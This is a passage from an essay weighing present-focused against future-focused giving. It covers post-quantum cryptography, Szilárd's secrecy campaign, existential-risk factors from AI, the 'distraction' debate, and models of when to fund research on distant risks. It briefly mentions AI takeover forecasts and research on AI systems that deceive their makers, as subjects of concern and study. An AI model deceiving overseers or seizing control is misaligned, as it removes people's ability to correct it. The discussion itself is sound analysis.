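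An extra dollar does more good when a field has little funding, because returns diminish. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, only one major foundation treated AI risk as a main focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. They say this neglect is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure the argument would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term work. AI safety has grown a good deal since then, so the case for giving it another dollar is weaker, unless the risk or the opportunities have grown too.

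Like future people, a child in Borno has no vote in any of the countries that could easily afford her bed net, although she has a government of her own and relatives who can complain to it. People may also neglect a problem for the good reason that nobody knows how to make progress on it.

Threats also become less neglected as they get closer. On 2 December 2026, nine technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised to help move the internet to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. By then, they had good commercial reasons to help. A donor who wants to fund work that nobody else will should therefore look for work whose commercial value is still many years away. Another approach is to change how governments make decisions. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist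 Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

### Answers that take longer than the warning

Hanson's advice to wait works only if people can catch up once a threat has taken shape. Encryption shows how they can run out of time. The systems that protect most online traffic depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once someone does.

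The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to prepare for quantum computers. If a secret has to last *x* years, the switch to new encryption takes *y* years, and a quantum computer that can break current encryption is *z* years away, people are already late if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. They also have to invent the new encryption before they can switch to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed about eight years to publish its first standards, which came out in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. Federal agencies must switch their most important systems by the end of 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption, and the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

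Suppose an agency switches to quantum-resistant encryption in 2035 and its medical records must stay secret for another fifteen years. They are safe only if no quantum computer can break the old encryption before 2050. In 2024 NIST cited an article suggesting that such machines could appear within a decade. So even a programme that began in 2016 may have started too late for some records. More money would have shortened the work, but only partly, because cryptographers need time to attack each new design and then repair it.

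Knowledge also lasts longer than most of what money can buy. Once someone finds a safe encryption method, every country and every later generation can use it at almost no extra cost. Discoveries can go out of date, though, and cryptographers expect this. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, writes that the field "is designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". A more serious difficulty is that dangerous knowledge lasts just as long, and people with bad intentions can use it.

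### How early work has turned out

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, is the usual example of someone who saw a danger early and acted on it. In 1934 he secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction, more than four years before the discovery of fission and eleven years before the first atomic bomb. The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). Szilárd had told the Admiralty that his process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

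For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Katja Grace investigated what Szilárd's efforts achieved. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, and that it isn't clear which of these he wanted. In March 1939, experiments confirmed that fission releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed, which made a chain reaction look feasible. As OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts, Enrico Fermi thought physicists should publish the result, while Szilárd and Edward Teller wanted to withhold it. Szilárd got further this time, persuading many scientists to hold back sensitive papers. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published, and Grace concludes that his paper led several world powers to start weapons programmes.

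Szilárd's campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project, but that project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. He and Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939. The government set up a committee in response, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilárd was right about the physics years before most of his colleagues took the danger seriously, but he may have changed very little. The secrecy he wanted needed everyone's cooperation, and one refusal was enough to undo most of it.

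NIST's programme needed less cooperation and has gone better so far. Two of its three standards rely on structured lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions with a regular algebraic pattern. The third uses different mathematics, in case someone finds a weakness in lattices. When NIST (2024) published the standards, it encouraged organisations to start switching as soon as possible. NIST has also chosen HQC as a second method for exchanging keys.

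These precautions faced an early test from AI in 2026. In July, an AI system working with a human researcher found a shortcut that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was still reviewing, according to CyberScoop. HAWK is no longer a candidate, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. On 30 November, the AI company Anthropic published a more general result, a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind NIST's two main standards. Because of this algorithm, longer keys add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

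In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of independent cryptographers found that, at the key sizes used in practice, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The panel expects someone to improve the algorithm soon, but still advises continuing the switch, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the encryption now in use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Anthropic's view that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Biometric Update reports that NIST (2026) responded on 3 December by reaffirming its confidence in the standards and promising a faster timetable for retiring the old encryption, without giving dates.

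The programme may also help in a way that nobody planned. In early December, US agencies said that other discoveries by AI companies affect the security of encryption in use today, although they saw no immediate or widespread threat. Details of those discoveries remain secret. Officials responded by urging people to move faster to the new standards, which exist only because NIST started preparing for quantum computers in 2016.

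This is good evidence for early research, with two reservations. Nobody has yet used a quantum computer to break real encryption, so most of the benefit is still a forecast. The problem was also unusually clear, because mathematicians have known since 1994 how a quantum computer would attack today's systems, and they can test a proposed replacement by trying to break it. The problem is much vaguer for researchers worried about an AI system that nobody has built.

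In its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to find out how often people have prepared for a threat without that kind of feedback. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases, scoring them on factors such as how novel the threat was and how far ahead people acted. None was clearly as far-sighted as Szilárd's. The closest was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance. AI Impacts dates the first resistant bacteria to more than twenty years later, but scientists had reported some by 1942, so the case probably deserves a lower score. Most of the people had more feedback than one would expect. The Swiss, for example, learned from other countries' wars while building their mountain defences. AI Impacts draws no firm conclusion from this. Researchers on AI risk may also have more feedback than they think, or their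 problem may be unusual.

Asteroids are another threat that scientists could define precisely. By 2012, NASA's search had found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and all of those over ten kilometres in 99% of the sky. The search showed that the danger was small, though it has arguably saved nobody, since none of these asteroids was on course to hit us. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid striking in the next century is now about 1 in 150 million. On their figures, another $100 spent on the search now does about 1,700 times less good than the average $100 did up to 2012, and knowing this frees money for other risks.

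Early research on pandemics has saved lives. In 2017, scientists studying MERS, a coronavirus disease that had appeared five years earlier, published a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best prepares the immune system. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used the same technique in their COVID-19 vaccines, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine within ten weeks of the new virus's genome becoming public. But MERS was already killing people, and the scientists could test their idea on animals, so their success supports research on present diseases about as much as research on future ones.

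The record of AI safety is harder to judge. Thinking about human-level AI was mostly speculative until about 2000, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Alan Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, but he thought conjectures were useful because they suggest lines of research. In 2017, researchers concerned with safety helped develop a way to train AI on human feedback, which companies later used to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions. It is unclear whether this made the world safer, because it also made the models far more useful and probably sped up their spread. In 2020, MIRI announced that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

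Some early warnings were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They didn't, partly because farmers began to grow much more food. AI Impacts notes that his case somewhat resembles AI risk, because he warned of severe consequences from a novel threat, had no help from the wider scientific community, and didn't expect much feedback along the way. No one could have told from those features alone which of the two warnings to believe.

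### Why the successes don't give a success rate

Counting these cases could overstate how often early research succeeds, because successes are more likely to be remembered than failures. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a post about a research project for MIRI, Carl Shulman listed historical examples of people who predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on it. He warned that many of them are known because of their prescience or impact. Suppose that 1,000 groups prepared for distant threats and 20 succeeded, and that historians remember 15 of the successes and five of the failures. The success rate among the remembered cases would be 75%, but the true rate would be 2%.

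The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If early work prevents a disaster, people may decide there was never any danger and leave the work off the list, or even count it as a response to a false alarm.

A short list of precedents is ambiguous too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases resembling AI development in which scientists or companies organised themselves to reduce the risks of a technology. They include Szilárd's secrecy campaign and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the dangers of moving genes between organisms, which Grace also studied for MIRI. AI Impacts asks whether efforts like these are rare because few people try or because most attempts fail. Only widespread failure would be a reason for pessimism about AI safety. Single cases can still suggest what to watch for, and Ord (2022) recommends reading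 the history of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

Measuring a success rate requires listing the attempts before knowing their outcomes and then following all of them. NIST's competition comes close to this on a small scale. It accepted 69 proposals into its first round in 2017 and has since chosen five. A donor who backed one of the 69 at random would have had about a 1 in 14 chance of paying for a method that NIST chose, whereas funding the whole competition would have helped to produce all five.

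## The case for refusing to choose

In the arguments so far, present-focused and future-focused work compete for the same money and time. Some people think it is a mistake to see them as rivals. They have argued this mostly about AI, where people who study biased software and people who study human extinction have spent years criticizing each other's priorities.

"We don't have to choose" can mean at least three things, any of which could be true without the others. It can mean that today's harms make a later catastrophe more likely, so reducing them also protects the future. It can mean that the same piece of work, such as a better way to inspect AI models, can help with both present and future problems. Or it can mean only that the two kinds of work draw on different money and people, so neither loses when the other grows.

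### How present harms could feed future ones

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) begins with Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, something that may not threaten humanity's survival directly but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive the war, but the countries fighting it might build more dangerous weapons than they would have in peacetime.

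They argue that AI systems already in use, or likely within a decade, could act as risk factors in several ways, even if nobody ever builds one with human-level general intelligence.

| Present effect of AI | What might follow | Existential risks it could increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More rivalry between states | An arms race with little care for safety, or a war | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, uncontrolled advanced AI |
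| Cheap mass surveillance | Governments that citizens can't resist | A permanent repressive regime |
| Polarisation and false beliefs spread online | Less cooperation in a crisis | Pandemics, climate change |
| Help with designing molecules | Malicious people designing pathogens | Engineered pandemics |
| Richer, more powerful technology companies | More lobbying and weaker regulation | Most of them, through worse political decisions |

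The route through social media has the most steps. Companies earn money from advertising, so they train recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees next, to keep people looking. Posts that make people angry hold attention well, so the systems show more of them. People become more polarised and believe more falsehoods. When a dangerous disease arrives and a government needs the public to wear masks, stay at home and accept vaccines, fewer people trust it enough to do so. The misinformation that spread during COVID-19 makes the last few steps plausible.

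The paper doesn't estimate how strong any of these effects are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that rivalry between states deserves the most research, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram, while surveillance bears on only one. But they call this conclusion highly uncertain, and they largely leave out the ways AI could reduce the same risks. Counting arrows can also mislead badly, because an arrow looks the same whether the effect is small or large. One arrow runs from AI to climate change, partly because training a single language model reportedly emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the world emits more than 35 billion tonnes a year. AI does use far more electricity now than it did then.

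Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how such harms might combine. She contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI would be abrupt, as when a superintelligent system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

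Her example is a story set in 2040, in which no single AI system is powerful enough to threaten humanity. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals have taken control of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes what the authorities tell them. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

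The two hypotheses call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need central control of advanced AI, somewhat like the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks need many separate bodies, each watching one part of society and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for signs of a wider crash.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Her weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the result is catastrophic but not existential, is easier to defend. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis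 less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but a donor would also need to know how much a given reduction in, say, disinformation would lower the risk, and nobody has worked that out.

The argument also helps some present causes much more than others. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram has no path that begins with biased decisions, which are among the most studied harms of AI. Kasirzadeh's story briefly mentions discriminatory profiling, but she says that not all social risks have existential implications. The claim that present harms contribute to future ones therefore gives someone who works on racial bias in prison sentencing little extra reason to do so. Their best reason is still that bias wrongs people now. It would be even harder to draw a convincing path from malaria to human extinction.

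Even a convincing link between present and future dangers need not lead to funding both kinds of work. Two essays accept such a link and use it as a reason to work on present dangers. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that people could accidentally cause enormous numbers of deaths with flawed, not very intelligent AI, for example by connecting it to nuclear weapons. It concludes that we should refocus on present concerns, partly because this would also counter longer-term risks. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that people misusing AI could do whatever we fear from a rogue system, and much sooner.

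### Work that helps with both

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, gives two examples of research that could be useful now and later. One is interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. A bank might use it to learn why its software keeps refusing loans to people from one neighbourhood, and a safety researcher might use it to check whether a much more capable model is deceiving her. The other is research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a road sign with a few stickers that cause a self-driving car to misread it. Krakovna wanted more people to study these problems in current systems while asking whether their solutions would still work in more advanced ones.

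Baum (2018), *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Baum thinks the more important division is between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who want to benefit society could work together in three ways.

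They could persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. If a researcher gets used to asking whom a product might hurt, she will probably keep asking as products become more powerful. They could also do technical research that applies to AI of any kind. Baum's example is a 2016 paper on preventing accidents in the AI systems of the time. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, thought it unnecessary to distinguish near-term from long-term AI. Finally, they could work on policy. Lawyers who learn about AI in order to write rules for self-driving cars will be better prepared for anything more dangerous, and laws written in general terms can outlast the technology that prompted them. Baum expected that emphasising near-term AI would often be best, because researchers and governments were already interested in it.

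*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) gives people worried about the present and people worried about the long term reasons to pay attention to each other. Those worried about the long term should care about today's research, policies and collaborations because these may limit what anyone can do later. For example, a government that sets up an office to audit hiring software will already have inspectors and legal powers if it needs to audit a more dangerous system. Those worried about the present can benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

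*Bridging the gap* recommends that the two communities look for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for a decision that people accept for different reasons. One person might vote for compulsory audits because she worries about discrimination, and another because he worries about AI that deceives its makers. Something like this happened when DAIR's researchers backed the pause letter's proposal for watermarks. Also in 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems with AI could help prevent extinction.

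Both sides can clearly support some of the same work, but it is less clear how much. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by whether they used terms typical of AI safety, AI ethics, or both.

| Papers | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety terms only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
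| Ethics terms only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

In the network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The division looks less severe at the level of individual authors, since 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. These labels are rough, because a single word can put a paper in the "both" category. Still, a fair number of researchers seem willing to work in both fields, even if few papers combine them.

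Roytburg and Miller suggest that the overlap may stay limited because safety and ethics researchers frame problems differently. Safety researchers tend to treat a failure as a badly specified goal, which an engineer can try to fix. Ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose goals the system serves, and their remedy may be a new law or a different owner. An engineer can test whether a model resists adversarial examples, but she can't make a company accountable to its workers by training its model differently.

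### Whether they compete for attention and money

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It called such talk fearmongering and said that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. An article in *Scientific American* similarly said that the companies' own research was directing regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

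In a reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, who once directed a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that for a technology that might kill everyone, a crude upper limit on acceptable risk would be the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million, so anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs to be extraordinarily sure.

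This is a good reply to someone who says the risk is too speculative to discuss. It doesn't answer the complaint about distraction, because a real danger can still draw attention away from other real dangers. Price also asks why we shouldn't care about both, and says it would be inefficient to specialise too much (Henrik Sætra and John Danaher have made similar points). But he grants that time and money are finite and that people have to choose.

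Some people argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks one version of this argument into two causal steps. The talk would have to increase hype and investment in AI, and the hype would then have to draw attention away from present harms. Either step could fail. ChatGPT's release may have caused the investment, which then caused the worry about extinction. A company that attracts a lot of investment may also have more reason to fix the harms that embarrass it.

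The answer may also depend on the resource. Krakovna considered media attention, money and talent separately:

- **Media attention.** She thought that coverage of superintelligence had done more harm than good, and would have been very happy for journalists to cover only today's systems.
- **Money.** She saw "two growing pies" that barely overlapped. Much of the money for long-term safety came from donors like Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, who were unlikely to pay for anything else.
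- **Talent.** Long-term safety was still tiny, and it attracted people who would probably not have worked on algorithmic bias anyway.

That was in 2018. AI safety has grown a great deal since then, so her point about talent in particular may no longer hold.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test of whether concern about future risks draws attention away from present harms. It describes three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split evenly between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten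 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines on the average rating.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
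| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

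A *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines really made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p*-values because they were testing many hypotheses, which makes some false alarms likely. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, although the effect was not significant when they repeated the question on a ten-point scale in the third study. The headlines didn't reliably reduce any of the ratings for immediate harm. The one worrying result is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, whose *p*-value is just above the threshold. That fall was probably chance, because it did not appear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000.

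Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This fits with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action. The paper tested messages on 1,063 people and found that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction might therefore do better by talking about present harms.

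But the experiments measured concern, which doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten. Front-page space, legislative hearings and foundation budgets are limited, so giving more to one kind of harm leaves less for the other. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines once, which tells us little about years of coverage. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

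The evidence from what institutions did after the 2023 debate is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round-table discussions on risk were about subjects related to existential risk. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so at least one critic of the pause letter kept this funder. DAIR might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, which also suggests that neither field has driven the other out of the main conferences, though we can't know what papers people would otherwise have written.

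Some politicians think attention is limited. A House of Lords committee said that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry instead that immediate problems distract from slower threats. They cite the concern that COVID-19 drew governments' attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation, and they expect an AI arms race to have a similar effect. If they are right, anyone who uses the paths to extinction they describe to argue for present-focused work can't also assume that attention is unlimited.

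### When the long term is three years away

Many of these arguments date from a time when "long-term" AI meant AI decades away. Baum's presentists included Oren Etzioni, who had suggested that AI more than 25 years off was not worth attention. Estimates have since become much shorter. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that even "long" timelines had become short, and that self-described sceptics now often talked about ten or twenty years. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

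GiveWell waits about three years before reviewing how one of its grants turned out. If Christiano is right, even someone who ignores everything after 2030 has a strong reason to work on preventing AI takeover, and the dispute is no longer about how much future generations matter.

Experts' lists of near-term worries have also become hard to sort into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which specialists chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), followed by the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6% each). Some of these are familiar harms, and others sound like the beginning of a catastrophe. The survey covered only those five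 years, so it doesn't show how many of the experts expect something worse soon afterwards.

In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, shorter timelines bring the two sides closer on time but not on certainty. People have measured how often biased software makes mistakes, while an AI takeover is still a forecast, even if the forecast is for 2029. Someone who objects to unproven work can object just as much when the date is close. Shorter timelines also make some of the shared projects less useful. It takes years to change what researchers care about, or to train a generation of lawyers who understand AI, so if Christiano is right, Baum's plan may be too slow.

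The overlap between present and future problems is also mostly specific to AI. Malaria and the welfare of people in the year 10,000 remain separate problems, whatever anyone forecasts about AI.

### "Both" is not a ratio

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, say that critics who want to put AI safety aside for something more important create a false appearance of scarcity, and that safety is "in no way an either-or issue". A society can indeed pay for more than one thing, but a foundation with $10 million to give away this year does face scarcity. The advice to fund both doesn't settle how to divide the money, since the foundation could follow it by giving $9.9 million to bed nets and $100,000 to AI research, or the reverse.

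Krakovna's two-pies argument doesn't help such a foundation much. If one donor will pay only for long-term safety and another only for work on discrimination, the two causes don't compete for money. But that is because each donor has already chosen, and a funder willing to support either cause still has to decide between them.

Funding work that serves both purposes is an attractive way out, but it may not be the best use of the money. Suppose that $1 million buys the following amounts of good, in invented units:

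| Project | Present good | Future good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing hiring software | 10 | 1 |
| Research on deception by advanced AI | 1 | 10 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 6 |

If a unit of future good counts as much as a unit of present good, interpretability scores highest, with 12 against 11 for each of the others. If future good counts double, the research on deception scores 21 and interpretability 18. If it counts half, the audit scores highest. With these numbers, interpretability is the best choice only for someone who weights future good between 0.8 and 1.25 times as heavily as present good. A more productive shared project would be the best choice over a wider range, but the donor would still have to know roughly how much weight she gives the future.

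Baum expects people who want AI to benefit society to keep disagreeing about which effects matter most. He also admits that an ethic focused on the long term can seem harsh, because it implies that most present issues are trivial in comparison.

Kasirzadeh comes closest to giving a ratio. She says researchers should give as much attention to how social harms build up into existential threats as to how a superintelligent AI might fail. But both are routes to an existential catastrophe, so this split leaves out work to reduce social harms for their own sake. She also doesn't say why the split should be equal, and it would be a coincidence if an exactly equal split did the most good.

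## When work on a future problem is worth most

A donor who has settled how much weight to give the future still has to decide when to spend the money. A year of research on AI safety might be worth far more in 2036 than in 2026, because people will understand the problem better, or it might be worth nothing, because it may be too late. Timing also affects the comparison with present problems. If research on a distant threat achieves little today, the donor could buy bed nets this year and fund that research later.

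### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

In 2014 Ord compared the effects that favour working on a future risk now with those that favour waiting. The main reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing in advance which work will matter. Suppose someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve her part anyway, or that she should have been working on regulation. She couldn't have known any of this at the start, but she could have waited until she did. Hanson argues for waiting for much the same reason.

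Ord then described four effects that favour starting early. Course setting means checking whether people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them if so. If a community is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, each year of delay produces more specialists it doesn't need. Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, and whoever gets it sooner has longer to use it.

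Growth means using labour now to have more of it later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades as it would now. Recruiting people can do much better, and Ord thought that an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. This can't continue forever, because recruitment slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

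The last effect is serial depth. Some work has stages that must be done in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord was least sure of this effect because the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most. NIST's eight years of work on its first quantum-resistant standards suggest that lead times can be much longer.

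Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much. He offered no calculation for either number. If both guesses are right, two jobs started at the same time might differ in value by a factor of a hundred. He also allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk is real or to make a subject respectable enough for academics to take up, but the reason for doing it would then be its effect on direction and growth.

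Even after a tenfold penalty, AI safety work would do 400 times as much good per dollar as bed nets on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious count of future people. For someone who accepts their figures, the main alternative to funding AI research now is saving the money to fund it later. A further factor of ten matters much more to someone who thinks the figures are a hundred times too high.

Ord later added a note about an argument he had missed, which his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out. The argument concerns what to do when nobody knows how long there is to wait.

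### Why one more unit of work is worth 1/*x*

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that making AI safe will take somewhere between 100 and 100 million researcher-years. That range contains six tenfold steps, and suppose the true figure is equally likely to lie in any of them. Then 1,000 researcher-years give a one in six chance of success, 10,000 give two in six, and each further tenfold increase adds another sixth. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of *x*, the total work that people do before they need the answer:

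chance of success = log₁₀(*x* ÷ 100) ÷ 6

The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve, about 0.072 ÷ *x*. If the total will be 1,000 researcher-years, one more adds 0.007 percentage points to the chance of success. The constant depends on the width of the range and would double if the range covered three tenfold steps instead of six. Cotton-Barratt drops it from his simpler formulas because it will rarely differ much between two problems. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1/*x*, which matches the pattern of diminishing returns that 80,000 Hours thinks is most likely.

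If advanced AI arrives soon, little work will have been done on its dangers, so each unit of work will count for more. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives in 2030, while people who start later can also work on one that arrives in 2080. So someone who is unsure of the date has a reason to prepare for an early arrival, even if it is unlikely.

### Counting the work that others will do later

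A problem's neglectedness therefore depends on *x*, which includes everything that anyone will spend on it before the deadline, though people usually judge it by what the world spends this year. Suppose two problems each receive $10 million a year, growing by 10% a year, and one will arrive in five years and the other in fifty. The first will have received about $61 million before it arrives, and the second about $11.6 billion. They look equally neglected today, but by the 1/*x* rule the next dollar does about 190 times as much for the first.

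The usual comparison with malaria has the same flaw. It sets one year's malaria budget against one year's budget for a distant threat, which makes the threat look more neglected than it is. Malaria receives billions of dollars a year, so it looks crowded beside any field that receives a few million. But only money that has already arrived can protect a child during this year's malaria season, while a donor in 2050 can still help prevent a catastrophe in 2080.

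This argument is about how many others will be able to help people in 2080, and it doesn't imply that those people matter less than the child does. The later money isn't guaranteed either, since governments may lose interest or the catastrophe may come early. Some estimates already allow for later work, at least in principle. For example, Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes has to exclude any that later researchers would have prevented anyway, which makes the figure even harder to guess.

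Work done now can also attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt built one model that ignores this effect and another that assumes an extreme version of it.

### Whether to prepare for an early or a late arrival

He split the future into two periods. AI might arrive "soon", within twenty years of 2015, or "later", in the fifty years after that. In his first model, work done now has no effect on how much others do. The value *v* of one more unit aimed at soon (S), compared with one aimed at later (L), is then a product of three ratios:

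*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

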